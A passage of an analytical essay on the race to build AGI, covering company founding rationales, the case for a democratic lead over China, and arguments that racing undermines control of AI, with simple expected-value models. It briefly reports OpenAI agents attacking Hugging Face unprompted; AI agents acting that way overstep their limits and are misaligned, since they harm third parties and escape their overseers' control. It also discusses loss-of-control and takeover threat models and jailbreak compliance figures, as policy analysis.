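This amounts to giving up the winner-takes-all premise, at least in company finance. If Altman is right that there will be many AGI companies, the fear that led to OpenAI's founding was exaggerated or is out of date. The cap would have mattered most if he is wrong and one company pulls far ahead. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of the restructuring, describes OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development. On that reading, replacing Google with another company that owed its profits to shareholders would not have been enough.

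### The promise to stop competing

A developer who wants a safe world and does not need to win should be willing to lose to a careful rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

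In the model from the previous section, a careful rival with good values has an r close to 1, so OpenAI would lose little by coming second. Racing such a rival would mostly lower a, the chance that anyone keeps control of the AI. The company repeated the idea in 2019, when it said it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

The weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. It can always judge that a rival's values are doubtful or that the rival's chance of success is less than even. Two equally matched developers could also each wait for the other to step aside. Under the charter, OpenAI must also be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", which gives it a reason to stay in front.

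The promise has since faded, though OpenAI never formally withdrew it. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) notes that the new principles published that April do not mention stepping aside for anyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, warns instead that a small group could come to hold power. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow frontier work when necessary. OpenAI followed this in November with a proposal for shared limits. A slowdown of that kind could achieve much more than one company's withdrawal, but it needs the agreement of rivals, whereas OpenAI could have kept its 2018 promise on its own.

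### DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

DeepMind's founders had no leading AGI company to catch up with in 2010. Their slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which appeals to scientific benefits and does not depend on cosmic stakes or on gaining control. It was Musk who described their philosophy as "one mind to rule the world". Hassabis has since argued for an international AGI research effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which someone seeking sole control would be unlikely to want.

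Seven former leaders of OpenAI set up Anthropic in 2021. The company justifies building advanced AI mainly by the influence this gives it over safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to work on. It has also called its existence a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. This strategy requires Anthropic to be near the front, but it doesn't require the company to be first or anyone to end up ruling the world. In its document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic lists a takeover by a small group, including Anthropic itself, among the worst possible outcomes. Dario Amodei does appeal to military power when he argues for a lead over China, but that argument is about which countries should lead.

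In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI. That July he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but he thought this was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He also wanted a third option besides Google and OpenAI. The company's official aim is to understand the universe, and Musk thinks a curious enough AI would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

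Of the four companies, xAI comes closest to invoking cosmic stakes. Musk testified that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it", according to Roytburg, and when SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 he wrote of extending consciousness to the stars. But he started a rival to OpenAI for the same reason he had once started a rival to Google. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes the trial judge telling the lawyers that Musk, despite the risks he described, was creating a company "in the exact same space".

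### Does another competitor help?

The founders' reasoning is most persuasive when it doesn't depend on winning. If AGI is coming and one company is far ahead, a founder who stays out won't prevent it and will have no say in how it arrives. A rival company can end the monopoly, hire researchers who would otherwise have worked for the leader, test safety methods on real systems, and get a hearing from governments, all of which can be worthwhile even if it finishes third.

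OpenAI did end the monopoly, though Musk, who had paid for much of OpenAI, had not expected it to. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who worked for Musk at Tesla, reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted between 20 and 30 each. That December Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in its resources. OpenAI then got those resources, largely from Microsoft, and released ChatGPT in 2022.

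The earlier model can also give an estimate of the value of breaking a monopoly, again with invented numbers. An outsider who trusts none of the founders might value permanent rule by any one developer at 0.5 and a future without a single ruler at 0.85. A lone developer is certain to take over (d = 1) and has an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI, so the future is worth 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.40. If a second developer cuts d to 0.5, the expected value of a future in which AI stays under control rises from 0.5 to 0.675. The outsider should welcome the newcomer unless competition lowers the chance of control from 80% to below about 59%.

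Suppose it lowers that chance to 70%, and then a third developer arrives and cuts d from 0.5 to 0.4. The bracket rises only to 0.71, and the outsider can now accept a fall of at most 3.5 points. Each new company does less to reduce monopoly than the last, while the pressure it adds can affect safety at every company. The argument was therefore much better for OpenAI in 2015 than for xAI in 2023, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing. Anthropic's case depends less on this and more on whether it improves safety from inside the race, as it claims to.

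Even the second developer may not reduce d. In Bostrom's fast scenario, a competitor some months behind cannot stop the leader, and two competitors who are level may each skip safety checks to get there first. Having several companies build AGI is also far from the distributed future that Altman described in 2015. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he was still worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI.

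Critics say OpenAI started the race it was meant to make safe, and the timing gives them some support. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to keep it for safety research. ChatGPT came out that November, Anthropic began offering Claude to customers the following March, and in April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as Musk's paid expert, said the leaders of AI companies were caught in a race they could not leave, and PC Gamer reports that he included Google DeepMind. Russell expects the first company to reach AGI to have a large and growing lead, but according to the Jamaica Gleaner, he told the court that the "winner-take-all" struggle is itself a threat to humanity.

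OpenAI plausibly brought the race forward by some years and made it more commercial, but "started" is probably too strong. Google and Facebook were spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed, and someone else would very likely have turned large language models into a product. Still, a later start would have given safety researchers more years to work under less pressure. Karpathy had also warned Musk in 2018 that a laboratory that publishes its research but can't keep up may only be helping the leader "for free".

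The same problem arises with countries. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain what OpenAI developed. If he was right, founding another American lab to balance Google would also give China one more place to copy from.

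## The case for a democratic lead over China

Advocates of a democratic lead over China apply the founders' reasoning to governments. They argue that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it matters what kind of state the developer answers to, because an autocracy could use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow and perhaps to impose its rule abroad. They want the United States and its allies to get well ahead and stay there, chiefly by keeping advanced computer chips out of China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for this in a series of essays since 2024.

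### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei writes mostly about how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. He is less hopeful about peace and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, because it can help any side in a conflict, and better surveillance and propaganda would especially help autocrats.

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once, which puts it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wants democracies to have the upper hand when it arrives. His "current guess" at how to manage that is the entente strategy. He credits the name, and roughly the plan, to a RAND paper that had not yet appeared.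 The steps are:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI.
2. It scales up its AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
4. It uses the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy, which is the carrot. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
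6. Its worst adversaries, by now isolated, find that they are better off giving up the competition, sharing in the benefits and not having to fight a superior enemy.

Amodei thinks that if all this works, the outcome could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the democracies without a serious rival, and around then the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy. Amodei hedges the claim heavily, writing that the coalition's advantage might be "just a temporary one", that the coalition "may be able" to make it last, and that the whole plan would be very difficult.

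Amodei also hopes that AI will weaken autocracies from inside. Democracies could offer people in those countries AI services that their governments cannot block, including something like a pocket version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. This is in tension with the bargain in step 6, because a ruling party that expects the coalition's AI to coach its dissidents has a good reason to refuse a deal that could weaken its hold on power. He says only that the balance between carrot and stick will take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

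Amodei restated the plan in June 2026 with clearer terms of membership. Members would share chips freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the standards. He would like the whole world to join eventually, but if some regimes stay outside, he wants the coalition to contain and outcompete them.

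### Rule without human enforcers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explains why he fears an AI-powered autocracy much more than an ordinary one. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. AI systems might have no such limits. A country with powerful AI could also overwhelm countries without it, which Amodei likens to "a war between humans and mice". If one state used AI both to carry out its orders and to overwhelm other countries, the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship.

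He describes four tools such a state might use. Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Surveillance AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could influence people over years. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan strategy and decide how to combine the other three.

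Amodei then ranks the actors he worries about, in order of severity:

- The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people would be the likeliest victims.
- Democracies that are competitive in AI come next. They need these tools to defend themselves, but the tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own population.
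- Other non-democratic countries with large datacentres could seize them and run the AI inside, although they couldn't develop the most advanced models themselves.
- AI companies, including his own, have the models and the expertise and could influence millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold, though some people rely on it. Others rely on defensive technology, but he argues that only comparably powerful AI could supply it, so protection depends on a balance of power in AI. That balance might be unstable, because AI that improves itself could let the leader keep extending its lead. He wants to make sure that no authoritarian country gets this "runaway advantage" first.

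In a 2024 footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI's contribution to building better AI would matter less than people imagine. By January 2026, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought it might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. The 2024 essay did not need the premise that the winner takes all, but his later fear of a runaway advantage introduces it.

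He doesn't rely on it entirely, though. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. He compares this to the rival tyrannies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home "entirely illegitimate". He would allow autonomous weapons, but under strict oversight, because his main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In his June 2026 essay, he proposed banning their domestic use and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. He also wanted anyone facing government action, such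 as a prosecution, to have AI at least as capable as the government's.

### A lead as room for caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more military version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), published four months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons and uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but American-led forces with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

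Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which was the gap in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would equal less than two years of ordinary progress. But like Bostrom, he thinks even months could be decisive if AI improved itself very quickly.

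He says he wants democracies to win because free societies can correct their mistakes, not simply because "our values are better". He doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with an obedient robot police force would face no coups or popular rebellions and could lock in one plan for everybody.

Aschenbrenner's most distinctive argument for a lead is about safety. Developers may have to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so it would probably be too afraid to stop. Aschenbrenner calls using a lead this way "cashing in" part of it. He thinks a treaty that slows everyone down is unlikely to hold, because any signatory that secretly raced ahead could gain too much.

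Once an American victory was clear, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal in which the United States shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and against the spread of dangerous weapons. Beijing would find that easier to accept than Amodei's effort to spread democracy, but the deal would leave the CCP free to use AI on its own citizens. The offer would also come only after the race was decided, and Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first while it is still open, for instance by disabling a rival's AI clusters before the rival's lead becomes permanent.

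### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lead Chinese AI developers by 12 to 24 months. In May 2026, its *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* argued that they could "lock in" this advantage if they acted soon. It estimated the existing American lead at several months or more.

In the first scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster and sells cheap AI infrastructure to poorer countries, while its hackers use AI to get into other countries' critical systems.

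The second scenario shows why Anthropic describes the competition as having four fronts. Intelligence, meaning who has the most capable models, is the most important. But a country could make up for weaker models through domestic adoption (using AI throughout its economy and government) or global distribution (supplying the AI that other countries use). The last front is resilience, meaning staying politically stable while AI transforms the economy.

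Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are already less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. In US government tests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

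These figures are a reason to prefer that Chinese models stay behind, but they are not evidence that a wider gap would make American companies more careful, because each American laboratory's closest competitors are usually other American laboratories. If Anthropic were two months behind OpenAI, a two-year national lead over China would give OpenAI little room to slow down. Aschenbrenner's argument for a safety margin has the same problem. Companies could use the margin only if the leading ones agreed to slow down together or their government made them.

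Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory" and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. Other passages in the same paper describe something closer to a race that can be won. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and predicts that an advantage in computing power will produce better algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". These views are compatible if a lead can last for years without being permanent, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how long it would last.

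Its policy aims are narrower than the language of racing suggests. It calls for the US government to close loopholes that let Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign datacentres, and to promote exports of American AI. It also calls for the government to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer cheaply copies the abilities of someone else's model by training its own on that model's outputs. Anthropic's standing *Policy* page likewise supports building a democratic lead and limiting what authoritarian regimes can develop and deploy.

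In the earlier model, racing raised our side's chance of coming first from 0.70 to 0.85 but lowered the chance of keeping the AI under control. Suppose chip controls bring the same gain by slowing China, and leave the chance of keeping the AI under control at 0.80. If the winner takes all and China's future is half as good as ours, the expected value rises from 0.680 to 0.740 of the stake. If the first developer has a one-in-five chance of lasting control of the future, it rises only to 0.692. Chip controls are therefore easier to defend than racing, unless they provoke China into hurrying or refusing to cooperate on safety. In the one-in-five case, a drop of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of keeping the AI under control would cancel the gain.

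### Hegemony, a temporary lead, or denial

Only some of these arguments need the premise that the winner takes all. The argument for permanent hegemony does, because democracies cannot keep their lead forever if followers can always catch up. Such a permanent lead, an "eternal 1991", also requires the leading countries to remain democracies, which Amodei's own ranking of dangers gives some reason to doubt. He presents this outcome as an optimistic possibility, not a forecast.

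A temporary lead requires much less than a permanent one. Amodei expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the next several years, while China still cannot make enough advanced chips. A lead during those years could be worth having even if it later disappeared, but the leader would have to use it to obtain something that lasts, such as reliable alignment methods, better defences or an international agreement. Otherwise, if China gets in 2030 what the United States had in 2028, for example, the lead will only have delayed the feared harms of Chinese AI by two years.

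People who mainly want to deny the lead to an autocracy need the winner-takes-all premise, applied to China, if they fear that China would conquer or dominate the world. It would be inconsistent to assume that the technology would make a Chinese lead permanent but an American lead only temporary. A defender could reply that the governments differ in willingness, because a dictatorship might use an advantage that a democracy would leave unused, as the United States did after 1945. But this reply still requires the advantage to be large enough to use.

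If advocates of a democratic lead fear repression inside China and its client states, they don't need the premise that whoever builds AGI first will control the long-term future. But an American lead does not solve the problem of repression, because a government can use models a year or two behind the best to police citizens who have no powerful AI. Restricting its supply of chips might limit how thoroughly it can do so.

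Aschenbrenner wants a temporary lead for the sake of safety, but he also believes that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", a strong form of the winner-takes-all premise. Neither he nor Amodei nor Anthropic bases the case for a democratic lead on control of the lightcone. In his chapter, Aschenbrenner looks no further ahead than whether freedom can survive "for the next century and beyond".

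### How the idea reached Washington

American officials worried about Chinese AI before many of them thought about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, begins with Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used similar arguments to ask for larger military budgets. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. All this was ordinary commercial and military rivalry, which can continue without a permanent winner.

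The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer, citing WIRED, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan among the people behind them. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. His background connects the theory to the policy, but it doesn't show that the theory motivated the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling computing power.

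According to Transformer, three ideas spread through policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together they imply that a long rivalry has become an emergency, with little time to act and no chance to recover from losing. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

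The same month, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, appealed to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They predicted that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027 and said Trump had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

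Trump's advisers still spoke of a race, but they meant something different by it. On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that alarmed American investors and politicians. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, took it as proof that Biden's safety rules had held American companies back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people had misunderstood R1, which fitted a steady, years-long fall in the cost of AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, so he preferred China to run its AI on American chips rather than learn to make its own, while Anthropic wanted to withhold those chips.

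Chhabra, who had served in the Biden White House, was working for Anthropic by December 2025. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and that access to chips was the most significant factor the United States could control.

### Objections to the race framing

Transformer's main objection is that China may not be racing for AGI. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI, and the government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they are pursuing AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

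In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the CCP to "wake up" once AGI looked close. He compared it to Google, which seemed hopelessly behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was competing strongly a year and a half later. This is plausible, and a government could also take over a private laboratory that had built AGI without its help. But China's present intentions still matter for how fast the United States should move. If Beijing has not started racing to AGI, the United States has more time for safety than the race framing implies, and a conspicuous American race is one of the things most likely to make Beijing start.

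That worry is an example of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticises Amodei for ignoring it. There is a little evidence of this effect. Transformer quotes the policy scholar Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

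Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to negotiate more seriously with a United States that is clearly ahead. Both could be true at different times, if a rival resists while it can still catch up and bargains once it can't. The dangerous period would then be the one before it falls too far behind to catch up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND, proposes a different way to manage this danger, which is to make the United States resilient enough that it need not fear coming second. They regard an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will dominate, as a serious security risk in itself. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further and argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against America's security interests.

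Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei has not shown how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, or why models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei's June 2026 essay partly answers this. He writes that a country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The example illustrates the danger but does not show that factories and supply lines could keep up with the geniuses. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

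Critics also accuse some advocates of a lead over China of self-interest. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essays appeared, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using export controls to justify regulation that would entrench its own position, and argues that controls alone will not make the world depend on American technology. Transformer has a potential conflict of interest too, because its main funder also financed RAND and another think tank that promoted the controls.

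Anthropic stands to gain if Chinese rivals have fewer chips and cannot copy its models. It also gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies are based. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't settle whether an autocracy with the best AI would be dangerous.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

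In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the whole industry to slow down. It gave two reasons: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

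The second of these measures fills the gap in Aschenbrenner's argument, because it would let American companies slow down together. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. A lead of 12 to 24 months, as in Anthropic's favourable scenario, would be just long enough for such a delay. If the lead were only several months, China would also have to slow down, or chip controls would have to hold it back.

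In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead should be measured in computing power, not months. By his account, the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, so it could match China's research with a fraction of its own chips and devote the rest to safety, security and putting AI to use. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. Parrack's argument is the stronger one as long as export controls work and China cannot steal or distil the leading models. If China can steal or distil them, Parrack regards the American lead as "functionally illusory", and he counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

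Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. In November, ABC News reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before.

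## The case that a race defeats its own purpose

Some critics of racing accept most of what its advocates believe about the power of superintelligence, but object that a race makes it less likely that any human will control it. In the formula used earlier, racing raises the chance that our side finishes first but lowers the chance that the winner keeps control of the AI. If it lowers the chance of control enough, racing can make a country less likely to get what it wanted, even while improving its odds of beating its rival.

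### Tegmark's suicide race

In his 2024 essay against the entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks this because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

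He writes that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. Most of what companies called alignment taught models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such systems was extremely primitive.

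Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for control. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because if it lost the race it would much rather its rival's AGI stayed under control, and so would share the plan. This inference is too quick, because a company could have commercial reasons for secrecy. Methods that make an AI do what its developers want also make it a better product. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are consistent with his view that companies are scaling up AI faster than they learn to control it, but they don't establish that the problem is insoluble in the time left.

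Even if he is right about control, it doesn't follow that one side should stop alone. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence has only a 5% chance of controlling it, that the winner takes all, and that a Chinese future is half as good as an American one. If the United States races and has an 85% chance of finishing first, the expected value is 4.6% of the value of an American future. If it stops and China carries on, the expected value is 2.5%. Both values are very low, but stopping alone is worse, so the case for stopping depends on the rival stopping too.

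Tegmark thinks an uncontrollable AGI would overthrow the government of whichever country built it, so each government has a selfish reason to ban it at home. He would let companies go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, as long as it met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer quantitative guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. The United States and China could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

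This requires both governments to share Tegmark's estimate of the danger, and a government that puts the risk at 10% might well take that risk. His definition also leaves regulators to judge how likely a system is to escape control. AI companies now mostly sell agents that work for long periods on their own, and nobody can reliably calculate how often such an agent will escape control, so a strict regulator might have to ban many of them. Tegmark says that waiting even another couple of decades for beneficial AGI would be worthwhile. By Ord's figures, people who believe the stakes are cosmic should consider that delay a small loss.

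### The Manhattan trap

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this a suicide race too. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, made a case against such a race that does not depend on Tegmark's pessimism, since they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They start from two beliefs a government must hold for racing to make sense: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They conclude from these beliefs that a race risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

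A superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power only by neutralising its nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack American data centres and chip factories while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a war. The rival might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it isn't racing and the United States has nobody to beat. The United States might build in secret, but a project of that size is very hard to hide. Or the rival might believe it can still win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety. The rival will also keep up if it can steal the technology, and will have more reason to attack if it can't.

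Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is also more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. Other states could keep pace or intervene if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Methods that controlled the weaker system might then fail on the stronger one, and there would be very little time to develop new ones. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier. A crash programme run in secret would give the public little chance to set limits beforehand.

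The argument about war is the strongest, and more so the larger the prize. Anyone who thinks the winner will rule the lightcone should expect Beijing to take desperate risks to prevent an American victory if it thinks so too. But a government can take superintelligence seriously enough to fund a programme without being sure enough to attack a nuclear power over it.

The argument about control is weaker. AI is harder to control if it improves suddenly rather than gradually, but that could mean the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, and Katzke and Futerman do not say which. They also concede that a leader might pull away gradually, though they think this is less likely.

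The danger to democracy isn't decisive either. An American coup is possible, but an advocate of racing considers autocracy nearly certain if China wins. The danger does weaken the case for racing, because it narrows the gap between the two futures, and that gap is the reason for taking risks to win.

The argument also applies to fewer people than it might seem to. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from seeking a general technological advantage over China, which they describe as the dominant aim in American politics when they wrote. People can seek that general advantage without believing in a decisive one.

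### How much trust restraint requires

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both countries score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. On these numbers, even quite poor verification would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

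The numbers are only illustrative, and another example in the same paper has a very different result. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of disaster, and stopping carries a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state that cares only about its survival will build.

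That state would prefer stopping only if it were more than 90% sure of China's restraint. If the risks of war and of dictatorship at home raised the total danger of building to 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure. The quality of verification needed depends on the size of the risks that Katzke and Futerman leave open.

They are optimistic about verification because the data centres would be too big to hide from satellites, and because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. They note that verification could become harder if developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power or across many sites.

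### Racing teams in a simple model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates how much safety competing developers would give up. In its model, each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s, using its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

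A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore 1 − r, where r is the earlier formula's value for a future under the rival. The number μ sets how much skill matters. A weak team can win by cutting corners if μ is small, but cutting corners gains little if μ is large.

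Suppose there are five teams, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all five were completely safe, each would have a one-in-five chance of winning and there would be no danger. But if one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or half a percentage point, for an expected gain of 0.005. The change also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if that team wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.002. The team therefore lowers its safety, and the others reason the same way.

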